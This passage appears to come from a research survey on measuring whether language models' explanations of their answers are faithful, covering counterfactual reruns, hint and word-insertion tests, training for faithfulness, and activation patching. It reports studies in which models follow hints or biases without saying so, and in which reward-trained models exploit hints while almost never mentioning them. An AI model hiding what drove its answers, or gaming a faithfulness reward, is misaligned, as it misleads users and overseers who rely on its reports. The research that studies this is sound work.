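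In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified varying batch size as the main cause of different outputs from the same input. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company argued against a common theory that blames processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, because a typical forward pass usually contains no operation of the kind this theory requires. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before this change and that all the runs matched after it.

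The remedy makes models slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version and about 34 percent for its own, which is part of SGLang, an open-source program for running models. LMSYS tested its version on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, running 50 trials per test. One test produced 18 different outputs in the normal mode, but every test produced only one in the deterministic mode. At the time, the deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

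Rounding doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four different batches. The output changed in only one of the batches, starting at the 58th token. This shows that batching can change an answer, but not how often it does.

The effect on long answers can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 competition maths problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points when the model ran in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The variation almost disappeared with the more precise FP32 format.

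An investigator checking a self-explanation may not need perfect repeatability. If a model picks C in all 20 reruns of the original prompt and B in all 20 reruns without the expert, rounding is not a plausible explanation for the difference. With white-box access, the investigator can also check how close the top two tokens were in probability.

If B and C were nearly tied, other users' requests may have been a cause of the answer in the counterfactual sense, since the model might have picked B on a quieter server. The model couldn't have mentioned those requests in its explanation because it had no information about them. Like the event that finally brings down Davidson's defective bridge, they may explain why the model picked C on this occasion, but not why B and C were so close.

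### What hosted models withhold

Investigators often can't do an exact rerun of a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers. The company may not let them see or set the seed. It may also hide the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or show only a summary. Investigators then can't check whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, or keep the reasoning fixed while changing something else.

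Companies can also update a model without changing its name. An investigator who runs every prompt with the cue in March and every prompt without it in April could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the cue. Alternating the two prompts reduces this risk, because an update then affects both about equally. Hidden seeds and varying batches matter less if the investigator measures how often the model gives each answer instead of trying to reproduce individual runs exactly.

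### Two rates for one question

Suppose a model can answer a question with X or Y. It answers X in 90 percent of runs when the prompt contains a cue, and in 22 percent when it doesn't. An investigator can estimate these rates by resampling, or running each prompt many times with new random numbers. A thousand runs of each prompt would normally give the rates to within about three percentage points. If the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are visible, one forward pass for each prompt is enough.

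These rates are more informative than those in the word-pair study because both come from one model answering one question. The word-pair rates were averages over students who may have differed from one another. By Lewis's looser definition, the cue was a cause of X in every run where the input included the cue and the model answered X, because X would have been much less likely without the cue.

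Resampling can't tell us for certain whether one particular run that gave X would have given Y without the cue. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the chance that this X depended on the cue is between 0.76 and 0.87. More resampling won't narrow that range, because each run shows the result of only one of the two prompts. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the same point about medical treatment.

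After a run that gave X, the investigator could run the model again without the cue. The new run would give Y 78 percent of the time, but that is just the ordinary rate of Y without the cue. The investigator would have changed the random numbers as well as the cue.

### Keeping the random draw fixed

Reusing the original random number solves this problem and gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. One common method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it.

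Suppose the draw is 0.15. If X comes first on the line, its segment runs from 0 to 0.90 with the cue and from 0 to 0.22 without it. The draw gives X both times, so this X didn't depend on the cue. If Y comes first, X's segment runs from 0.10 to 1 with the cue and from 0.78 to 1 without it. The same draw gives X with the cue and Y without it, so this X depended on the cue.

| Order of tokens on the line | Draw of 0.15, with cue | Draw of 0.15, without cue | Share of all Xs that depend on the cue |
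|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | X | X | 76% |
| Y always first | X | Y | 76% |
| More probable token first | X | Y | 87% |

All three methods give X at the same rates, 90 percent with the cue and 22 percent without it, so resampling can't distinguish them. The third method reaches the upper limit because it puts X first with the cue and Y first without it, so every draw below 0.78 switches from X to Y when the cue is removed.

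With more than two options, the order can produce stranger results. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent, and another treatment would change these to 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent. Suppose the second outcome occurred. With the outcomes in this order on the line, the same draw under the other treatment would have given the third outcome. With the last two swapped, it would have given the fourth. A change to the fourth is at least plausible, because the other treatment makes it more likely, but a change to the third is odd, because the other treatment makes the third less likely and leaves the probability of the second unchanged.

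Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out such cases. A different outcome may replace the one that occurred only if its probability has gone up relative to the probability of the one that occurred. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition. It draws a separate random number g for each token from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, then picks the token with the highest value of

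log p(token) + g(token)

where p is the token's probability. Over many draws, this picks each token as often as its probability requires. In our example, the method picks X whenever g(Y) − g(X) is less than log[p(X)/p(Y)], which is about 2.2 with the cue and −1.3 without it. If the difference between the random numbers was 0.5, this X depended on the cue. If it was −2, the model would have answered X anyway. The cue never changes an X to a Y, so the share of Xs that depend on it is at the lower limit of 76 percent.

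Two research groups independently applied this method to language models in 2024. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and ran the model again. The new story diverged from the original after a few words when the model used new random numbers, but only after more than a sentence when it reused the original ones. Lyra's story ended in regret, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love. When the researchers instead deleted "trusty" from the ship's description, only the last few words of the story changed.

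They also used the method to look for bias. Llama 3 wrote census records for fictional people, in which men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and continued the record with the same random numbers. Incomes stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men, a pattern that the original medians did not show.

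The second group's paper, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024), covers texts whose random numbers nobody had saved. Its algorithm draws random numbers that could have produced the text, then reuses them after a change to the model. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible alternatives. In one test, the researchers edited an older model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55 percent of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details changed too, such as who founded the museum.

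Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can satisfy counterfactual stability but give different counterfactuals. They favour Gumbel noise partly because it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent random noise. This is a reasonable basis for a convention, but it doesn't show how any particular sampler works. SGLang's deterministic mode uses Gumbel noise, so an investigator who reruns it with the same seed and a changed prompt learns what that program would have produced. If the original program used another method, a Gumbel counterfactual describes a different program with the same probabilities.

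*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) identifies another limitation. Reusing Gumbel noise always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a new run, whatever the token means. In our example, the chance of X without the cue rises from 22 to 24 percent. Suppose a model answers "B" when B stands for Ben, and the investigator then swaps the labels so that B stands for Amara. Reusing the noise still makes "B" more likely, even though it now means choosing the other candidate. The paper proposes counterfactuals about features of an answer that are more abstract than its individual tokens.

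### Which answers the explanation is about

"I chose X because the expert recommended it" could be about this one answer, the model's tendency to answer X to this prompt, or its behaviour across many prompts. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so an investigator needs to decide which one to test.

The random draw may determine whether this particular X depended on the expert, but a self-explanation cannot reflect that. Suppose a model gives the same answer, word for word, in two runs with the same prompt. Because the random draws differed, the expert made the difference in one run but not in the other. When the user asks for an explanation, the model works from the same text and, apart from rounding, the same activations in both runs, so it is just as likely to credit the expert in one as in the other. If it credits the expert both times, it is right about one answer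 and wrong about the other.

It is usually better to test the model's tendency on this prompt, which resampling measures directly. This tendency depends on the weights, the prompt and settings such as temperature, but not on the order in which the software lists the tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also argues for studying the whole distribution of a model's outputs instead of one deterministic run. Greedy decoding can hide or exaggerate a cue's effect. If a cue raises the probability of X from 55 to 95 percent, greedy decoding gives X both times, so the cue seems to have had no effect. If a cue raises it from 49 to 51 percent, the greedy answer changes from Y to X even though the cue had little effect.

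Sometimes people care about one particular answer. A job applicant whom a model rejected may want to know whether it would have accepted her if her file had listed more experience. The investigator can tell her how likely rejection was with each version of the file, and give a range for the chance that her own rejection depended on the experience listed. To answer yes or no, the investigator would need the original random draw and the original sampler, unless the rates alone determined the answer.

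An investigator needs many questions to measure behaviour across prompts. Eftekharizadeh's expert cue raised the probability of the expert's option by about 66 percentage points on average. It might have had that effect on every question, or it might have completely changed the answer to two thirds of them and had no effect on the rest. Resampling each question separately would show which happened.

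A model's claim that the expert influenced its answer to one question can therefore be true or false regardless of whether experts influence most of its answers. A claim that the model generally follows experts also covers other questions, including ones the investigator hasn't tried.

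## Changing the prompt to see what moved the answer

An investigator can test whether a factor in the prompt influenced an answer by changing only that factor and running the model again. If the answer changes by more than sampling noise would explain, the factor made a difference. The investigator then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted words into prompts for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In one item, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the question is whether he is outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text left this open. After the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model gave a 94 percent probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that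 sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". In another item, a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy a field trip" also changed the model's answer, but this time the explanation included the added word: it was that being quiet contradicts exultant enjoyment.

Few readers would expect "greyish" to have any effect, so a test that relied on human guesses about what matters would have missed it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this word-insertion test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They combined random insertions with a program that searched for words likely to change the answer, and found unfaithful explanations for up to 59 percent of instances. That figure depends partly on how many words they tried, since each one was another chance to find an unfaithful explanation.

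### Scoring a hundred items

Suppose an investigator inserts one word into each of 100 questions, and the model's answer changes on 20 of them. The table shows how three invented models might explain their answers.

| | Names every inserted word | Names no inserted word | Names some inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, word named (*a*) | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Answer changed, word not named (*b*) | 0 | 20 | 8 |
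| Answer unchanged, word named (*c*) | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Answer unchanged, word not named (*d*) | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Share of changed answers with the word named | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Share of all items without an unexplained change | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| Correlation between changing and naming | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The obvious measure is how often the explanation names the word when the answer changed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect score on it by copying the whole question into every explanation, which would not help a reader learn which words mattered.

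Counting failures as a share of all items creates the opposite problem, because a model that never names the inserted words can still score high. It scores 80 percent if the words changed 20 of 100 answers, and 99 percent if they changed only one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this kind for models that answer questions about images. The paper warns that the score can approach its maximum when answers rarely change, so it also reports how often explanations name the factor when the answer did change.

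Siegel and colleagues prefer a correlation, which is positive only if the model names influential words more often than uninfluential ones. With the letters in the table, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the third model, this gives (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / 1,600, or 0.5. The correlation is undefined for a model that always or never names the word, but researchers treat it as zero because such a model's explanations don't indicate when the word influenced its answer.

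Recording only whether the answer changed can hide or exaggerate an influence, just as greedy decoding can. In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues therefore measured influence by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of option x before and after the edit. With two options, a word that raises one option's probability from 49 to 51 percent changes the preferred answer, but the distance is only 0.02. The distance is 0.48 if a word raises that probability from 1 to 49 percent, even though the preferred answer stays the same.

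The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. When Llama 2 70B answered common-sense questions with five options, its explanations left out the inserted word in 24 percent of the cases where the answer changed, the best result of the three tasks. But the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.08, the worst of the three. The explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned uninfluential words almost as often as influential ones. On the sentence-pair task, its explanations left out the word in 29 percent of such cases, but the correlation was 0.41.

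Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the edits change the answer. In one task that Siegel and colleagues used in 2025, only 1.4 percent of inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose our third model faced such a task and still named 60 percent of influential words and 10 percent of the others. Its correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.19, because nearly all the words it named would be uninfluential. When so few edits change the answer, a model can raise its score just by writing shorter explanations.

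To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted how often the model named influential words against how often it named uninfluential ones, and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that whether a word is named carries no information about its influence, and 1 is perfect. The measure doesn't depend on how many edits change the answer.

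Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that the larger models in each family gave more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. They found steady improvement with size among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones, so it would be rash to expect faithfulness to keep improving as models grow. Siegel and colleagues also point out that they used common-sense tasks, on which a capable model probably has no conflict between giving its real reasons and giving reasons that people like.

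### Following a hint without mentioning it

The advantage of inserting a hint rather than a random word is that the experimenter knows which way it should push the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. They attributed an answer to a supposed expert, or arranged worked examples so that the labels of their answers followed a pattern. These hints shifted the models' answers but were never mentioned in their written reasoning.

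Another of Turpin's tasks used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's group added weak evidence that made one person a slightly more plausible choice, which a biased model could cite as an acceptable reason for its answer. Some models' explanations cited this evidence even though their choices followed the stereotype.

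Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions. When the cue changed a model's answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

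Chen and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion later in 2025. Young reports that they tested six kinds of hint and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that influenced it only 39 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show that the rate depends on the hints and the scoring as well as the model. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

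Young then gave Chen's six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the type of hint. It was 53.9 percent for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's suggested answer, and 35.5 percent for what Young calls consistency hints. Young didn't test closed models, so we can't infer from these rates how often the newest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI acknowledge hints.

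The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The 41,832 runs amount to one run per model for each version of each question, so some answers may have changed because of noise. Young set the temperature to zero, but hosted models can vary even then. It is also hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

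The result also depends on which text the investigator reads. Young found keywords that suggested acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A keyword count is too weak to establish this, because a model can mention a hint without recognising its effect, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters in practice because users often see only the answer.

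### Removing an idea from a question

People usually explain choices by referring to ideas, such as a candidate's experience, which may be spread over several sentences. Matton and colleagues tested explanations at this level. In their first example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. One explanation in the second version credited the older woman with more life experience, although the model had usually passed over the older man, who had the same advantage.

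For their main experiments, the researchers had GPT-4o list the ideas in each question and rewrite the question with one idea removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version and estimated how much the edit changed the probability of each answer. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so they used a statistical model to pool the results for similar ideas across questions. Pooling assumes, for example, that if gender has a large effect on one question about job applicants, it probably has a large effect on others. Each language model's score is the correlation between an idea's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it.

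On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. This ranking is unreliable because the plausible ranges overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). Scores on 30 questions from medical licensing exams were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude.

The individual questions are more informative than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and GPT-4o is asked which of them is generally incompetent. It nearly always replied that it couldn't tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an estimated effect of 0.03 on the answer, and never cited their wealth, which had an estimated effect of 0.64. When the information about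 wealth was removed, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training makes models refuse to choose when a question mentions social identity. If so, the explanations left out a precaution against prejudice. We couldn't have distinguished that from an omitted prejudice using a low score alone.

We also learn something more useful by removing an idea than by inserting a word. Matton and colleagues point out that inserting a word tests the explanation of the altered question, which may be more or less faithful than the explanation of the original. A user who asked about the bake sale would want to know what in her own question influenced the answer.

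### What a mismatch can mean

These tests can fail a true explanation or pass a false one, sometimes because the edit changes several things at once. For example, a sentence saying that an expert favours option C adds an authority, but it also adds another mention of C. To separate the two effects, an investigator could add a sentence that mentions C equally often without recommending it.

An edit can also change too little. If someone deletes a patient's diabetes diagnosis from a case history but leaves in her insulin prescription, the model can still infer the diagnosis, so the diagnosis will seem to have had no effect on its answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when ideas are correlated like this, and suggest editing several of them together.

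Inserting random words can produce very odd sentences. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge how much sense each altered sentence made and kept the best 20 percent. When they checked such sentences for their later paper, many were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the best 5 percent. The model being tested might respond to a sentence's strangeness instead of the added word's meaning. The word would still be a cause of the new answer, but we might not learn much about how the model explains its answers to ordinary questions.

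A model can mention a factor without saying that it affected the answer. For example, it could write that a professor favours D but that it reached D independently. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an acknowledgement, even if the model would have chosen B without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the same criticism of hint experiments. An explanation that mentions the hint gets credit even when the hint didn't drive the decision, and one that accurately describes other parts of the model's reasoning fails if it omits the hint.

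The same paper argues that many supposedly unfaithful explanations are merely incomplete, because any short report has to leave things out. This is a fair objection to calling them false, since the factors they cite may also have mattered. But lack of space is a weak explanation for the omissions in Chen's experiment, where the reasoning that left out the hint was, according to Young, longer than the reasoning that mentioned it. And a reader deciding whether to trust the answer has good reason to want the hint included, whatever else the model reports.

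Several influences may each be too small to change the answer alone but change it together. An investigator who tests them one at a time and records only whether the answer changed may conclude that none of them mattered.

### Training models on their own measured influences

Researchers have recently tried to use these tests to make explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blacked out each word of an input in turn and recorded which omission most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to name that word when asked which had mattered most. To test the result, they blacked out the word the model named and checked whether its answer changed.

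The researchers used two older open-weight models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. When the 13B model classified social media posts as positive or negative, the share of its explanations that passed rose from 14.0 to 25.5 percent. This is better than it sounds, because blacking out even the most influential word changed the answer in only about 30 percent of the training examples they checked. With just two possible answers, blacking out any other single word could hardly change the answer more often.

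Doi and colleagues also trained models to give two other kinds of explanation: a copy of the input with the important word blacked out, and an edited input that should produce a different answer. Across both models, three tasks and three kinds of explanation, scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training the models on the correct answers to the same tasks usually left their explanations about the same or made them worse, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at the tasks.

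Cheah and colleagues trained models to write ordinary explanations instead. They inserted either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, into the prompt and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would have been rewarded only half the time.

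The table shows the correlation φ before and after training. Each row uses the same kind of insertion for training and testing.

| Model | Insertion | Training tasks, new questions | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

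Scores rose substantially on the tasks used in training, but only training on opinions clearly helped on unseen tasks. Training on one kind of insertion seldom helped with the other. In the paper's results table, Llama's score on random words did rise from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions, but Qwen3 showed no such gain. The paper's text describes Llama's transfer as going the other way, from random words to opinions.

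The results for opinions may overstate what the models learned about themselves. The inserted opinions always favoured a wrong answer, so if a model's answer matches the opinion, the opinion probably changed it, and if the answer doesn't match, the opinion probably had no effect. Anyone who saw the prompt and the answer could apply this rule. A model that learned the rule would give more accurate explanations, which is useful, but they wouldn't be evidence of inside knowledge about how it reached its answers. Comparing the model with an observer trained on the same examples would help to show whether the model had learned anything more.

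Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this on familiar tasks but still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers. So a model that can answer a direct question about an influence may still not volunteer the information.

### Is the training target only a proxy?

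These methods reward models for passing a test, which may not be the same as reporting what produced the answer. Cheah and colleagues concede that they use observable influence as a proxy for the model's internal computation, but argue that nobody can directly determine what caused a decision without access to that computation. They present their training as one safeguard alongside tests of the finished model and studies of its internals.

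The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Suppose a model's explanation is that it would have answered differently without the teacher's opinion. Deleting the opinion and rerunning the model directly tests that claim. But a changed answer is very little evidence about whether the model first ruled out two options and then compared the others. The training rewards only accuracy about whether the answer would have changed.

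The reward also crudely measures whether an explanation credits the right factor. One of Cheah's examples asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into another option led a model to choose the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained this choice by saying that Remy would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate". That contradicts the answer, but the explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word "tutorially". In another example, the inserted word was "smilingly". The model said the text didn't mention smiling, which seems to identify the right factor, but the explanation earned nothing because the software didn't match "smiling" with "smilingly". Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss paraphrases.

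To check whether models were gaming the reward in simpler ways, the researchers measured how long the explanations were and how much text they copied from the prompt. Copying didn't increase noticeably when models correctly named an influence. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something that had no effect, but they also give the reader less information.

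Another difficulty is that training changes the model, so a word that changed an answer at the start might no longer do so at the end. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and didn't update these records during training. They say the gains may partly reflect the models' answers drifting towards the old records, and propose measuring influence again at each step. How they calculated the final scores is also unclear. They write in one passage that they compared explanations with the trained model's current answers, but in their list of limitations that they used the original model's answers. If they used the original answers, a trained model might score highly by describing influences that no longer affect it.

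Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" because they accept that nobody can write down the true explanations in advance. To check whether their models had only learned tricks for passing the test, they looked at which words the models named. A model trained on the sentiment of posts tended to name words such as "not" and "hate" for that task, but named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" when it classified news stories by topic. This makes it unlikely that the model relied on a fixed list of words. It might still have learned which words usually matter for each kind of task, and an outsider could guess those too.

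Testing models on kinds of explanation they haven't practised is a stricter check. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy recommended this in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), and Doi and colleagues did it. Models trained to name important words also became better at editing an input to change the answer, which they hadn't been trained to do. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Learning to name important words in posts raised the share of faithful explanations by 7.2 percentage points for sentence pairs and 4.4 points for news stories, while the two other kinds of explanation improved little or not at all on new tasks.

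None of these experiments gave the models a strong reason to hide what had influenced them. Siegel and colleagues warn that models rewarded for both faithful explanations and explanations that people like could learn to be faithful except when people would disapprove of the real reason. A test that uses only harmless insertions would not reveal this. Young reports a result from Chen's experiments that makes the concern more concrete. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

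## Intervening on activations inside the model

Researchers with white-box access change a model's activations to investigate how it got from an expert's opinion in the prompt to answer C, and whether its later explanation drew on the opinion without mentioning it. Changing the prompt can show that the opinion made the model choose C, but it can't answer those two questions.

### Swapping activations between runs

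Activation patching takes three runs. Suppose a prompt contains a question and the sentence "An expert chose C", and the model gives C a probability of 0.90. This is the clean run, and the investigator saves its activations. In the second run, she changes the sentence to "An expert chose D", and the probability of C falls to 0.20. In the third run, she uses the altered prompt again but overwrites the activations at one place in the model with those from the clean run. The model calculates everything after that place as usual, and the probability of C rises to 0.62.

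The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that the swap restores:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

The score here is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.6. A score of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

A "place" is usually one token at one layer. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token and updates it by adding information copied from earlier tokens, through a process called attention, and the result of a calculation on that token alone. Information doesn't move from later tokens to earlier ones, so a swap at a token before the changed word has no effect. Mapping the whole model takes a separate patched run for every place, or 4,000 runs for 100 tokens and 40 layers.

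The scores for different places don't have to add up to 1. If the expert's letter passes through ten layers on its way to the answer, a swap at any one of them may restore most of the probability. We also learn little from a high score at the first layer, because overwriting the activations for "D" before the model has done anything with them amounts to changing the letter back to "C".

The investigator can also copy an activation from the altered run into the clean one. This tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer, while copying from the clean run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree, for instance when another component compensates for the one she has disrupted.

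How the researcher alters the prompt also matters. Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the important words. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared this with replacing the words, in a test where a small model, Gemma-2 2B, judged whether a statement defied common sense. When they replaced words to make an illogical statement logical, the model switched its answer. When they added noise, it gave the two answers similar probabilities. They argue that noise can damage the model's ability to do the task, so a high recovery score might mean only that the swap had repaired the damage. Replacing words avoids this problem, but the new words must have as many tokens as the old ones so that the positions in the two runs line up.

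### Present is not the same as used

Researchers also study activations by probing, or training a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as which option the expert named. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, the activations contain that information. But probing changes nothing in the model, so it can't show that the model uses the information. With an expert cue, the classifier is almost certain to succeed, because the prompt includes the option's letter.

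Eftekharizadeh found that information about the cue was about equally easy to read from the activations of two Llama models, but had less than half as much influence on the smaller model's answers. A simple statistical model predicted how the activations would change when the cue named a different option, accounting for about 95 percent of the variation in the model with 3 billion weights and 94 percent in the one with 1 billion. The cue raised the rate of choosing the expert's option by 63.8 percentage points in the larger model and 29.7 points in the smaller one.

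Patching is better evidence that the model uses the information because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. It can still mislead, because inserted activations may disturb the output whatever information they carry. Eftekharizadeh also cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation affected the output through a dormant pathway rather than through the part that seemed responsible. A patching result therefore needs a matched control that makes a similar change without the relevant information.

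### A written step, edited and patched

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares patching with the simpler method of editing a model's written reasoning. The problems required a model to look up a chain of two to six facts about made-up names, so it couldn't answer from what it learned in training.

In an invented example, the prompt includes the facts that Dax's teacher is Wug, that Wug's neighbour is Fep and that Tov's neighbour is Zup. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Wug" as its first step and then answers "Fep". In an altered prompt, Dax's teacher is Tov, so the model writes "Tov" instead. The researchers save the activations at "Tov", return to the original prompt, and use them to overwrite the activations at "Wug". The written step still reads "Wug". If the model relies on the content of the step, it should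 now answer "Zup".

The researchers counted a success only if the model gave that predicted answer. This is stricter than checking whether patching lowers accuracy, since any damage could do that. For the text edit, they replaced "Wug" with "Tov" in the written step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of 873 cases. Patching at layer 8 of 36 did so in 76.9 percent of 851 cases, while putting the same activations at random positions outside the step did so in 11.3 percent. The paper's figures for the 851 cases that had both tests imply roughly these counts:

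| | Patch gave the predicted answer | Patch did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gave the predicted answer | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit did not | 14 | 86 |

Two other checks suggest that the patches worked as intended. Patching after the model had answered never changed the answer. Patching in a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1 to 15 percent of cases. The effect of patching a step also disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the model had already moved the step's content to later tokens.

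Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the written steps, and that its scores should be treated as upper limits. A model may follow an edited step because it rereads the text, even if it would normally reach the answer in another way.

But patching may understate the dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. So a model that answers "Fep" after the patch may have relied on the step by taking the old name from a lower layer. The researchers' benchmark supports this. When they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite all its steps, only 83 percent of the answers matched the prediction. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the method. For example, when the two names had different numbers of tokens, the patch covered only part of the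 longer one.

Some evidence also supports the researchers' view. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on problems with six. If patching failed at a constant rate, the gap should have stayed about the same. The model may be more likely to work out a short problem without its written steps, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

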